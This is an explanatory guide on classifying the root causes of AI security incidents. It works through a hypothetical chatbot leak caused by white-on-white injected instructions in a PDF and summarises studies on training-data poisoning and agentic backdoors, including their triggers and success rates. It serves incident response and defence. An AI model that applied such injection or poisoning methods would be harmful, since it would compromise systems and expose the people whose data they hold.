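# Classifying the root causes of AI security incidents

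## AI security incidents and what is meant by their root cause

An AI security incident is an event in which someone attacks or compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. Confidentiality means that only authorized people and programs can access information. Integrity means that data and outputs stay accurate and complete, and availability means that authorized users can use the system when they need it. The same three properties apply to ordinary software, but attackers have additional ways to compromise an AI system because its behaviour also depends on its training data and the text it processes during use.

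Root-cause analysis is the part of incident response in which responders investigate why an attack succeeded. For example, the organization may have trained its model on unchecked data, a supplier may have shipped a component that an attacker had altered, or a warning may have gone unread. Sorting these causes into categories lets responders compare incidents, although published category schemes differ.

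### How an AI system comes together, and where attackers get in

An imaginary insurer wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about claims. Its engineers first collect data: old customer conversations, policy documents, and perhaps a vendor's dataset or text from the public web. An attacker can tamper with this data without accessing the insurer's computers, by leaving text where the collectors will find it.

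The next step is training, which sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Few organizations train a model from scratch. The insurer's engineers download a model that another company has trained and adjust it on their own data. Anyone who can change the data, the training code or the downloaded model can change the finished model.

The engineers then package the weights with the software libraries that run them, configuration files and a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. Outsiders wrote most of those libraries. An attacker who tampers with one of them, or who steals the build system's credentials, gets hostile code into the package without needing access to the model. At release, the engineers copy the package to the servers that customers use, where an attacker with the right permissions can swap one model file for another.

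When a customer types a question, software searches a retrieval store, the collection of documents that the model draws on for its answers, and adds the best matching passages to the question. The model may also call tools, which are functions that look up a record or send an email. An attacker can manipulate the model through the customer's question, the stored documents or the tools' replies, because all of them reach the model as input. Tools also increase the harm an attack can do, since they let a manipulated model act on other systems.

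Five types of attack come up often. Poisoning means altering training data, either to make a model worse in general or to give it one particular behaviour. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives the example of fake reviews that lead a model to favour certain products. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, such as a secret phrase in the input. Attackers can create one by poisoning the training data or by tampering directly with the weights.

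In an evasion attack, which comes after release, the attacker alters an input so that a sound model produces a wrong output, as when tape on a speed-limit sign makes a car misread the number. In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in a model's input that make it act against its operator's wishes. The attacker can type the instructions in directly or, in indirect prompt injection, leave them in a document or web page that the model will read later. Model theft means copying a model without its owner's consent, either by taking the weights or by collecting enough of the model's answers to build an imitation.

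*Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024) matches several of these attacks to the three security properties. Evasion harms integrity, and theft harms confidentiality. Poisoning harms integrity, or availability if the model performs too poorly to use. Which property prompt injection harms depends on the injected instructions.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a much longer catalogue of attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), the latest draft presented for public comment, arranges attacks by the stage of the life cycle at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It builds on the edition that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) published under the same title. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems, which take actions through tools, and now uses "SI", for super intelligence,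 where the earlier edition used "AI".

### What counts as an incident

Definitions of an AI security incident vary. Bieringer and colleagues define one as an event, circumstance or series of events that actually or potentially affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, and that leads to at least one of four harms. These are injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. They take this list from the OECD's definition of an AI incident.

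The paper notes that the word "potentially" extends the definition to potential compromises, and so to vulnerabilities and the results of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It adds that a stricter wording may be desirable later. The two halves of the definition conflict somewhat, because a tester's finding has usually harmed nobody and the harm condition therefore seems to exclude it.

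*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation for a NIST workshop, uses a working definition that does not require harm. An occurrence qualifies if it actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority, the three properties of the AI system, of another system that the AI enables or creates, or of information stored on either. This suits the study of causes better than a definition that requires harm. If a power cut stops a theft halfway, the weakness that let the thief in is the same as if the theft had succeeded.

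Both authors work at NIST, and they exclude a second group of events from this definition: harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI where nobody has compromised the system's security. Examples include a chatbot inventing a legal precedent and a criminal using a model to plan a crime. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, likewise limits the working definition to attacks in which AI is the victim or target, which excludes AI that only helps an attacker write a better phishing email. CoSAI draws a wider boundary and includes AI-written phishing in its catalogue of AI security incidents. This complicates cause analysis, because the phishing may succeed without any failure in the AI system's defences.

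The definition of an incident determines which events people investigate. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that most policy definitions, including those of the OECD and the EU AI Act, require harm to have already happened, while others include near misses. Two databases of "incidents" can therefore contain quite different events.

### Technique, vulnerability, cause, harm and blame

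Suppose the insurer's chatbot is now in service. Customers can attach files to a claim, and the software copies the files into the retrieval store. One customer attaches a PDF containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to fetch and list the forty most recent claims when a question mentions flood cover. The next day the same customer asks the chatbot about flood cover. The model receives the hidden instruction along with the question, calls the records tool, and prints the names and addresses of forty strangers. A clerk is supposed to inspect every file before it enters the store, but a manager suspended that rule in the spring to clear a backlog.

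The attack technique, indirect prompt injection, describes what the attacker did but not why it worked. The same PDF would have achieved nothing against a chatbot with no access to records.

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) includes weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls as well as in the system itself. The chatbot has at least two technical vulnerabilities. The model follows instructions that it finds in retrieved text, and the records tool will fetch any customer's file for anyone. Either could have existed for years without causing an incident. A vulnerability becomes a cause only when it contributes to a particular incident, and most systems have many that never contributed to one.

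Harm is the result of an incident, in this case the exposure of forty addresses and whatever the attacker does with them. It is a poor guide to cause, since a stolen database password would have exposed the same addresses. Sidhu and colleagues find that some existing classification schemes sort incidents by cause and others by harm.

Blame is a judgment about who ought to have acted differently. The manager's decision may have been a cause of the leak without being blameworthy, for instance if nobody had explained what the inspection was for. CoSAI advises reviewers to look for systemic improvements and leave blame aside. This has a practical benefit, because investigators need to hear from the people involved, and people who expect punishment have a motive to keep quiet.

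Even careful guidance can confuse attack techniques with root causes. CoSAI lists four kinds of causation for a review to consider: flaws in the architecture, errors in implementing controls, operational failures and "novel attack techniques". A technique's novelty may explain why nobody had prepared for the attack, but some condition in the system still let it through, and that condition is what the insurer's engineers can repair.

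### Trigger, contributing cause and root cause

The trigger is the event that set the incident off, in this case the question about flood cover. A contributing cause is any condition that made the incident possible, more likely or worse. A root cause is an underlying condition that let the incident happen, and fixing that condition would prevent a recurrence.

In practice, people use "root cause" loosely. Nelson and colleagues define incident, threat, vulnerability and technique in their glossary but not root cause, even though they ask responders to find it. They refer to "the root cause" and, a few lines later, to "underlying or systemic root causes". People disagree about whether a record should name one cause or several.

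Investigators usually use the but-for test to distinguish causes from conditions that were merely present. They take one condition at a time, imagine the same events without it, and ask whether the incident would still have happened. The results for the insurer might look like this.

| Condition | The same events without it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's question about flood cover | The next customer to ask about flood cover receives the records | Trigger |
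| The model follows instructions in retrieved text | The chatbot ignores the hidden line, and nothing leaks | Contributing cause |
| The records tool fetches any customer's file | The model follows the hidden line but can fetch only the attacker's own claim | Contributing cause and root cause |
| The manager suspended the inspection of files | The clerk may or may not notice white text on white | Open until someone tests the inspection on this file |
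| The tool has no limit on bulk lookups | A cut-off after ten lookups stops the leak at ten records | Contributing cause, because it made the leak worse |
| The model was one version out of date | The newer version leaks the records too | Not a cause |

The records tool counts as the root cause because fixing it would also stop the next malicious PDF, however it is worded, whereas banning questions about flood cover would stop only this one. The model's tendency to follow instructions in retrieved text is also an underlying condition, and some investigators would call it a second root cause. To fix it, the engineers would have to show that the model no longer follows any such instructions, which is much harder than restricting the tool to the logged-in customer's records.

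An investigator could go on to ask why the tool had such wide access. Perhaps the engineers gave the chatbot the same account that the claims clerks use, and nobody reviewed the choice. Finding this out would be useful because a rule on reviewing permissions would also protect the insurer's other systems. The questioning has to stop somewhere, and a sensible place is a condition that someone in the organization or at a supplier can change.

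The answers are claims about events that did not happen, so they need evidence, and a replay of the attack is often the best available. CoSAI points out that a model will not generally give exactly the same output twice for the same input. One replay without a leak therefore proves little, and investigators should run many. The test can also fail, such as when either of two conditions alone would have been enough to cause the incident.

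### Where cause analysis falls in the response cycle

The standard American guide to handling incidents is NIST's Special Publication 800-61, whose third revision Nelson and colleagues published in April 2025. It organizes incident handling under six functions. To prepare for incidents, organizations set policy (Govern), understand their risks (Identify) and put safeguards in place (Protect). Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Improvement, a category within Identify, continues throughout and uses lessons from all six functions.

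The 2012 edition had a simpler loop, with a separate stage for review after the incident was over. According to the newer edition, incidents were relatively rare then, and response usually took a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the newer edition recommends that organizations share lessons as soon as they learn them.

Cause analysis falls mainly under Respond. Responders establish the sequence of events and the assets involved in each, try to identify the vulnerabilities and the attackers, and look for root causes. Recover depends on the result, because Nelson and colleagues recommend remedying the root causes before a restored system goes back into production. If the insurer deletes the PDF and switches the chatbot back on without changing the records tool, the restored service will still have the vulnerability. The findings go into an after-action report at the end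 of recovery and into the improvement work.

This order depends on responders finding the cause in reasonable time. In-Q-Tel (2026), the investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, warns that understanding why an AI system went wrong can take weeks. It recommends writing a plan before deployment for containing the system in the meantime. For example, the insurer could disable the records tool and let the chatbot keep answering general questions.

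Revision 3 covers all kinds of cybersecurity incidents and contains little specific to AI. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the report on a May workshop, lists an update of SP 800-61 among the areas for future work. In the meantime, CoSAI has adapted the cycle to AI systems, and the repair it advises depends on the diagnosis. For a fault in the data, responders remove the poisoned material and rebuild anything the system derived from it. For a fault in the model, they roll back to a secure version, and for a fault in the deployment, they update prompts and strengthen controls. In the insurer's case, retraining the model on cleaner data would cost money and leave the records tool as open as before.

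A diagnosis also determines who has to make the repair. CoSAI recommends that each action from a review have an owner and a deadline. It makes providers responsible for the soundness of the model and its infrastructure, and makes the organizations that build on the model responsible for prompts, filtering and monitoring in their own applications. Under this division, the insurer is responsible for the records tool, while the provider is at least partly responsible for the model following planted text.

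Regulators also want to know what caused an incident. Bieringer and colleagues expected the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, then in draft, to require providers to report the root causes of serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act requires notification of a serious incident within 15 days, or within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. If the analysis takes longer, the first report can give only a provisional cause.

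The remaining purpose is to learn from other people's incidents. Fifty leaks through over-privileged tools would be a reason to change how everyone builds chatbots, while one insurer's leak would not be enough. Bieringer and colleagues cite aviation, where rigorous study of incidents has reduced casualties over time. When they surveyed AI security incidents in mid-2024, the only collection they knew of that focused on the subject held just 32.

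## Choosing a set of cause categories

Responders need a list of possible causes before they can record why an attack worked. Several organizations and research groups have published lists that look suitable, but some sort incidents by the part of the system involved, and others by the attacker's method, the technical fault, or who acted and when. Responders who overlook these differences can end up recording the name of an attack instead of its cause.

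### Lists for incident responders

CoSAI's guide has a different list of categories for each stage of a response. At triage, when responders confirm an incident and decide how urgent it is, they assign it to one of five domains. Data incidents cover poisoned training data, leaked data and tampered inputs. Model incidents cover theft, backdoors, inputs that fool the model, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers. Deployment incidents include prompt injection and jailbreaking, or bypassing a model's safety measures. Infrastructure incidents include unauthorized access to servers and attacks on software libraries. User interaction incidents include the use of AI to write malware.

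The domains combine the attacker's route with the area of impact, which makes some boundaries hard to apply. Altering a self-driving car's sensor data so that the car misreads a road sign is a data incident, while sticking tape on the sign is a model incident. The split is defensible because engineers would secure the sensor in the first case and make the model harder to fool in the second. At triage, though, responders may know only that the car misread a sign, so they may be unable to tell which category applies.

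CoSAI leaves identifying the cause to the post-incident review, which it recommends holding within one to two weeks of resolution. Reviewers choose from a list of design flaws, errors in implementing controls, operational failures and novel attack techniques. A design flaw requires changing the design, while an implementation error means somebody built a sound design incorrectly. The list has no category for bad data or a compromised supplier, so a reviewer would have to put a poisoned dataset under one of the existing categories.

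The guide's executive summary has two more lists. One groups incidents into performance failures, security vulnerabilities, ethical problems and misuse. The other, a single line on root-cause analysis, covers data, model, infrastructure and policy. An organization that adopts the guide needs to decide which list to use in its records.

Investigators who want hypotheses to test can start with the seven candidate causes in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026): data poisoning, backdoor insertion, prompt injection, RAG poisoning, jailbreaking, model drift, and supply-chain compromise or model substitution. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds retrieved text to a model's input, and RAG poisoning means planting material in the retrieval store. Model drift is a decline in accuracy as the data a model receives changes over time.

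Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this a root-cause taxonomy, but most of its items are attack techniques. In their running example, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorized transaction. One explanation they consider plausible is a weakness in the layer that authorizes the assistant's tools, but none of the seven categories covers it.

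The most useful addition to the list of causes is a null hypothesis that nobody attacked the system and a model working as built produced the harmful output. Investigators keep this explanation open until the evidence rules it out. A security team is likely to assume there was an attacker from the start, and a list made up only of attacks would encourage that assumption.

Bieringer and colleagues designed a form for reporting incidents. They first asked twelve industry experts in red teaming, security, AI governance or market oversight what it should contain. They compared the answers with existing databases and with model cards, the standard documents that describe a model, and four of the authors refined the result in discussion. Three authors then tried the draft on incidents from existing databases. They describe their tagging as consistent overall but give no agreement figure. The three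 disagreed about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third, and about whether an incident could affect other systems. A last round of expert feedback led to no significant changes.

One of the more than 25 questions on the finished form is about the root cause, which the instructions describe as the "underlying reason, design choice, or property of the system" that enables the attack. A sample answer is that an interface allowed unlimited queries, which let an attacker collect enough answers to build a copy of the model. Reporters enter the type of attack in a separate field, so they can name the technique without presenting it as the cause.

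The root-cause field is free text, so two analysts may describe the same fault in different words. Bieringer and colleagues recommend keeping open text to a minimum because it makes reports harder to analyse. One solution is to keep their field for the explanation and add a short list of categories beside it.

The form also splits the supply chain into data, model weights and code. Reporters state whether they used public data, whether the weights derive from an existing model, and which public code they ran. They give these details whether or not any of these parts contributed to the incident. The split helps with repair because replacing a dataset, a model and a software library are different jobs. The authors acknowledge that the form does not yet handle AI agents or systems with several models.

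### Schemes for failures and risks in general

Responders inside an organization can examine its logs and question its staff, but outsiders often have only news reports. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes a scheme designed for outsiders, called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). It has three linked lists: system purposes, such as translation; technologies, such as transformer neural networks; and technical causes of failure, such as biased data or conditions that changed after training.

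An annotator, the person who labels an incident, starts with the goal because it is nearly always clear from public reports. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal to see which technologies they involved, and infers likely causes from the goal, the technology and expert knowledge. Annotators mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain of it, or "potential" if the evidence is weaker but still favours it. They also attach the passages that support each label and explain their reasoning. In the first 41 incidents, just over half of the labels were "potential".

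Marking causes as "known" or "potential" makes uncertainty visible, but a wrong guess about one translation failure can still lead annotators to give the next one the same label. The marks help only if later annotators take them into account. The scheme also covers only technical causes, so it has no category for an ignored procedure, although Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives.

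The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, offers GMF labels alongside other schemes. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that these labels are optional and contributors fill them in inconsistently. Most records contain only basic details such as the title, date and parties involved.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere, uses a much simpler scheme. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and gives each risk one answer to each of three questions. The first is whether the risk is caused by a human, an AI system or "other". The second is whether the outcome is intentional, unintentional or "other". The third is whether the risk arises before deployment, after deployment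 or "other".

Slattery and colleagues built this causal taxonomy for potential risks, and MIT's AI Incident Tracker also applies it to past incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list the fit between risk categories and incident records as an open problem. One difficulty is that a single incident can have causes from different times. For example, engineers may set the wrong permissions before release and an attacker may exploit them a year later, so the analyst has to choose one of the two times or answer "other".

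### Vocabularies for describing attacks

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, surveyed attacks on agentic systems, using 98 of the 186 sources they screened. They divide the attacks into eight classes:

- prompt injection and action hijacking
- attacks on tools and the interfaces that connect them to a model
- poisoning of memory or retrieval stores
- attacks that spread between agents
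- backdoors that a trigger activates
- attacks on agents that operate a computer or write code
- malicious skills, which are reusable add-ons for agents, and other supply-chain attacks
- manipulation of an agent's goals, tasks or plans

Each attack goes into one class according to its decisive mechanism, while the entry point, target and impact go into separate fields. The classification also includes rules for difficult boundaries, which make the classes easier to apply. For instance, an attack belongs under memory and retrieval poisoning only if the stored material was indispensable, not if the store merely delivered instructions. However, the classes describe how an attack influences an agent, and the same mechanism can succeed because of different faults.

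*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue from the US non-profit research organization MITRE, describes attacks in finer detail. Its July 2026 release lists 16 tactics, which are attackers' goals, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. It also lists techniques for achieving those goals and labels each one feasible, demonstrated or realized. An analyst can list several techniques for one incident to describe the attack step by step.

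The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of software and hardware faults, so it covers the defender's side of an incident. Entry 1427 describes the weakness that prompt injection exploits. CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, a copy of the entry published by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, gives "prompt injection" only as an alternative name and calls it an "attack-oriented term". The entry therefore separates the fault from the attack, which a cause record should also do.

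VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, covers security incidents of every kind. The telecommunications company Verizon uses it to put data from almost a hundred contributors into a common form for an annual report on data breaches (*2026 DBIR Executive Summary*, 2026). An analyst records the actor, the action, the asset affected and the attribute harmed, such as confidentiality, and may enter more than one value for each. Verizon lists seven kinds of action: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental.

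VERIS can describe incidents that have no attacker because it includes error and environmental categories. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense maps VERIS to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, but omits both categories because ATT&CK does not cover unintentional errors or natural disasters. VERIS has no specific categories for poisoned training data or a model that follows instructions planted in its input, so an AI team would need to add that detail.

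### One prompt injection in ten classifications

These schemes classify the insurer's leak very differently. In that incident, an instruction hidden in a customer's PDF made the chatbot reveal forty strangers' details.

| Scheme | What it classifies | Entry for the insurer's leak |
|---|---|---|
| CoSAI, five domains | Attack route and area of impact | Deployment incident |
| CoSAI, review list | Kinds of causation | Design flaw (the tool's access); perhaps operational failure (the suspended inspection) |
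| Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Candidate explanations, mostly attacks | Prompt injection or RAG poisoning |
| Bieringer and colleagues | Separate facts about the incident | Root cause: the tool fetches any customer's file. Attack type: prompt injection |
| GMF, by Pittaras and McGregor | Goal, technology and technical failure | Question answering; language model; failure to separate instructions from data |
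| MIT causal taxonomy, by Slattery and colleagues | Who, with what intent, and when | Human, intentional, after deployment |
| *Agents of Chaos*, by Truong-Le and colleagues | Decisive attack mechanism | Prompt injection and action hijacking |
| ATLAS, by MITRE | The attacker's steps | Retrieval content crafting, RAG poisoning, prompt obfuscation and prompt injection |
| CWE | Weakness in the product | CWE-1427 |
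| VERIS | Actor, action, asset and attribute | External actor, hacking, customer records, confidentiality |

Some of these entries are debatable. Under the rules in *Agents of Chaos*, the leak counts as prompt injection if the store only delivered the instruction. If the model would have refused the same words in a customer's question, and obeyed them only because they came from the store, an analyst could argue for memory and retrieval poisoning. The MIT entry depends on whose act the analyst is classifying. The customer planted the text, but the model called the tool, so "other" would also be a reasonable answer for the entity.

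ATLAS gives the fullest account of the attack. Its entry for prompt obfuscation covers text in the same colour as the background, which is how the customer hid the instruction. The same four techniques would apply even if the records tool had been properly restricted and the attack had leaked nothing.

Only CoSAI's review list and the free-text field of Bieringer and colleagues would lead an investigator to the records tool, the condition the insurer most needs to fix. CWE-1427 and the GMF entry point to the model's tendency to follow planted text. The remaining entries describe the attack or its setting. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list has two names for the same act, so an investigator would have to choose between them.

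The insurer can combine the schemes because they describe different aspects of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues argue that applying several taxonomies to the same collection of incidents can be useful. The insurer could take the technique from ATLAS and the affected property from VERIS, and would then need only a short list of causes.

### Six working categories

The following six categories are one such list, a working synthesis of the schemes above. No published standard appears to use exactly this set, but the right-hand column shows where published categories come close.

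| Category | Test | Closest published match |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance failure | Did the system use data whose origin or integrity nobody had adequately checked? | Data poisoning and RAG poisoning in Dehghantanha and Homayoun; "data" in CoSAI's summary |
| Architecture vulnerability | Would the weakness remain if every component were genuine and untampered? | Architectural design flaws in CoSAI's review list; CWE-1427 for one particular weakness |
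| Pipeline integrity failure | Did someone make an unauthorized change to the organization's own process for training, building or releasing the system? | No direct match; unauthorized access in CoSAI's infrastructure domain overlaps with it |
| Supply-chain compromise | Did the harm arrive through a component that another organization made or controlled? | Supply-chain or model substitution compromise in Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
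| Human or process failure | Did a mistake, or a missing or ignored procedure, open the way to the incident? | Operational failures in CoSAI's review list; error in VERIS |
| Detection gap | Did missing or ineffective monitoring let the attack start or continue unnoticed? | No match as a cause; CoSAI assesses detection when it evaluates the response |

The matches are approximate. Data poisoning, for example, is something an attacker does, while a data provenance failure is the lack of a check that could have stopped it. The wording matters because the organization can add a check but cannot prevent strangers from writing malicious text. Backdoors have no row of their own because an attacker can create one through unchecked data, a tampered build or a supplier's model, and each requires a different repair.

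The table also has no row for CoSAI's implementation errors. A control that engineers built wrongly is an architecture vulnerability when deciding what to fix in the system, and a human or process failure when explaining how the mistake got through. Both may belong in the record. Novel attack techniques have no row because the record has a separate field for the technique.

In the insurer's case, the records tool is an architecture vulnerability because all its parts were genuine and it worked as the engineers had built it. The model's tendency to follow planted text goes in the same category because nobody had tampered with the model, even though another company trained it. The unchecked PDF is a data provenance failure. The manager's decision to suspend inspections is a human or process failure if tests show that a clerk would have caught the hidden text. This one attack therefore has causes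 in up to three categories.

The tests can overlap, and a poisoned dataset from a vendor passes at least two of them. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether any incident taxonomy can avoid both overlaps and gaps without its categories becoming too coarse to be informative. The six categories still overlap, which works when a record can list several contributing causes but causes difficulty when it allows only one.

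### What makes a scheme usable

A category should identify what needs repair and who can repair it. The insurer would take a "pipeline integrity failure" to the team that runs its build system, and a "supply-chain compromise" to a supplier and whoever approved that supplier. The MIT entry "human, intentional, after deployment" describes almost every attack on a working system. It may help a researcher compare attacks with accidents, but an engineer can't tell from it what to fix.

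"Prompt injection" is only a little better as a cause. The repair could be a restriction on the tool, a check on uploaded files or further training of the model, and each would have a different owner. Before adopting a scheme, an organization can test it by writing a likely repair and the job title of its owner beside each category. A category with several unrelated repairs probably needs splitting, and one with no repair probably describes the attack or the harm.

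Analysts also need to apply the categories consistently. The best figures come from Truong-Le and colleagues, who had two people code the same sources independently. The two coders chose the same one of eight classes for 78.62 per cent of the 159 attacks that both had recorded and classified. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.75, which is good for eight classes with difficult boundaries.

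Assigning categories is only part of the task. The coders recorded 280 and 251 attacks, but only 164 of the 367 distinct records appeared in both sets. They often disagreed about what counted as a separate attack before they classified it. Incident analysts face the same problem when one records "weak permissions" and another records three separate faults in the tool. A scheme therefore needs a rule for what counts as one cause, as well as definitions of the categories.

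The coders also agreed in only 40.91 per cent of cases on which part of the system a safeguard acts on. Deciding where a defence belongs may be harder than naming an attack, which would be a problem for any scheme that sorts causes by repair, including the six working categories. No published agreement figures exist for these six. Before relying on them, an organization could have two analysts separately classify the same twenty past incidents, compare the results, and rewrite any test the analysts interpreted differently.

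Categories should also stay useful long enough to compare incidents over time. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy built around specific technologies before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Categories such as unchecked data and missing monitoring should last longer, although the examples under them will change.

Finally, a scheme needs "unknown" and "no attack" options. Without "unknown", an analyst with poor evidence has to guess, and the guess looks like a finding to the next reader. VERIS handles this well because the software in Verizon's public repository can enter "unknown" where a record lacks a required value. The GMF marks serve a related purpose when an analyst has a likely answer but cannot confirm it.

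"Unknown" should also be separate from "other". In the MIT taxonomy, "other" in the entity column can mean that humans and AI caused a risk together, or that the source did not make the cause clear. About a fifth of the coded risks fall there. If an incident record used the same label, readers could not tell whether investigators had concluded that humans and AI both caused the incident or still needed to find the cause.

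"No attack" is a finding about the whole event, so it should be recorded separately from the cause categories. Suppose the insurer's chatbot had listed forty strangers' addresses because it misunderstood an honest question. This would not meet the definition of an AI security incident, so the case would pass to whoever handles ordinary malfunctions. The records tool would still need the same restriction, so the insurer should keep the cause entry when it closes the security case.

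## Telling data failures from model failures

Data provenance failures and architecture vulnerabilities are easy to confuse because both often cause a model to produce an output it should not. They need different repairs, because cleaning the data does not fix a weakness in the design.

### When unchecked data is the cause

Data provenance is the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. *Data Provenance*, part of a guide from the US research organization RAND, lists ways to check both. Metadata, authorship records and digital signatures help establish a document's origin. A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, shows whether the file has changed since the hash was computed. If an attacker poisoned the file before then, the hash will still match.

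In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers often use text from the public web, where anyone can post. Poisoning at this stage is a provenance failure if the developer collected pages without recording their sources or deciding which sources to trust.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. The insurer's engineers fine-tune their chatbot on old customer conversations, and a customer who wanted to influence the chatbot could have written dozens of them. The engineers don't check who wrote the examples or whether one person supplied a suspicious number of them.

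A corrupted retrieval store can cause harm even if the model is never trained on it. A planted document can affect the model's output whenever the search returns it, until someone deletes it. RAND recommends trust filters and content scoring so that the model draws only on vetted documents. A store that accepts files from anyone without such checks has a provenance failure, even if every file is intact.

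### How few poisoned documents are enough

Earlier research assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an unrealistic amount of text. In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested a fixed number of poisoned documents instead (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the larger models' training data contained far more clean text.

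The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of data. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

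The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. The attack counted as successful if it raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the output is, by more than 50 after the trigger. The actual rises exceeded 200.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. The researchers note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though this route has been studied less than poisoning of the web.

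The study has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents. They also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

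A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the later training. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, and then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that issue commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing "anthropic", which could occur in a user's own request.

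| Model size | Success with the file path | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these figures, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command, so the success rate per attempt is lower. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

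At 0.1 per cent, the poison amounted to about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. A few hundred documents can therefore teach a raw model a simple behaviour, but reliably producing a dangerous action after clean training has so far taken many more. Both studies used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. In the second study, the attack succeeded more often on larger models, so its authors expect models larger than those tested to be at least as vulnerable.

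The poison was also hard to find. Documents that stated the malicious rule as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change, worked much better than imitation conversations. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 92.7 per cent using the prose documents and 3.2 per cent using the conversations. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on capability tests, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

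This makes it difficult to decide what counts as an adequate check. If developers had to find every poisoned document, anyone who trained on web text would fail. A more realistic standard is whether the developer recorded its sources, limited its use of anonymous text, and could trace and remove a bad source later. If the developer did all this and the attack still worked, the poisoned data is a contributing cause, but calling it a "provenance failure" would wrongly imply that the developer neglected a check. Investigators should then examine what the agent could do. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to restrict and monitor an agent's commands. An agent that can run any downloaded script without approval also has an architecture vulnerability.

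### When the design is the cause

Evasion is a clear example of an architecture vulnerability because it works on a system nobody has tampered with. A car may misread the taped speed-limit sign even though engineers trained its model on accurate, well-documented photographs. They could train the model on altered signs or make the car compare its reading with a map, but rechecking where the photographs came from would not help.

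Leakage of training data is harder to classify. Under CoSAI's domains, stealing medical records used for training is a data incident, while reconstructing them through model inversion is a model incident. The theft exploits a weakness in storage, whereas the reconstruction is possible because the model has retained private details and its interface lets an attacker extract them. The records may be authentic and fully documented, so the weakness behind the reconstruction is an architecture vulnerability even if the best repair is to remove patients' names and train again. If nobody had permission to use the records, the approval process failed too.

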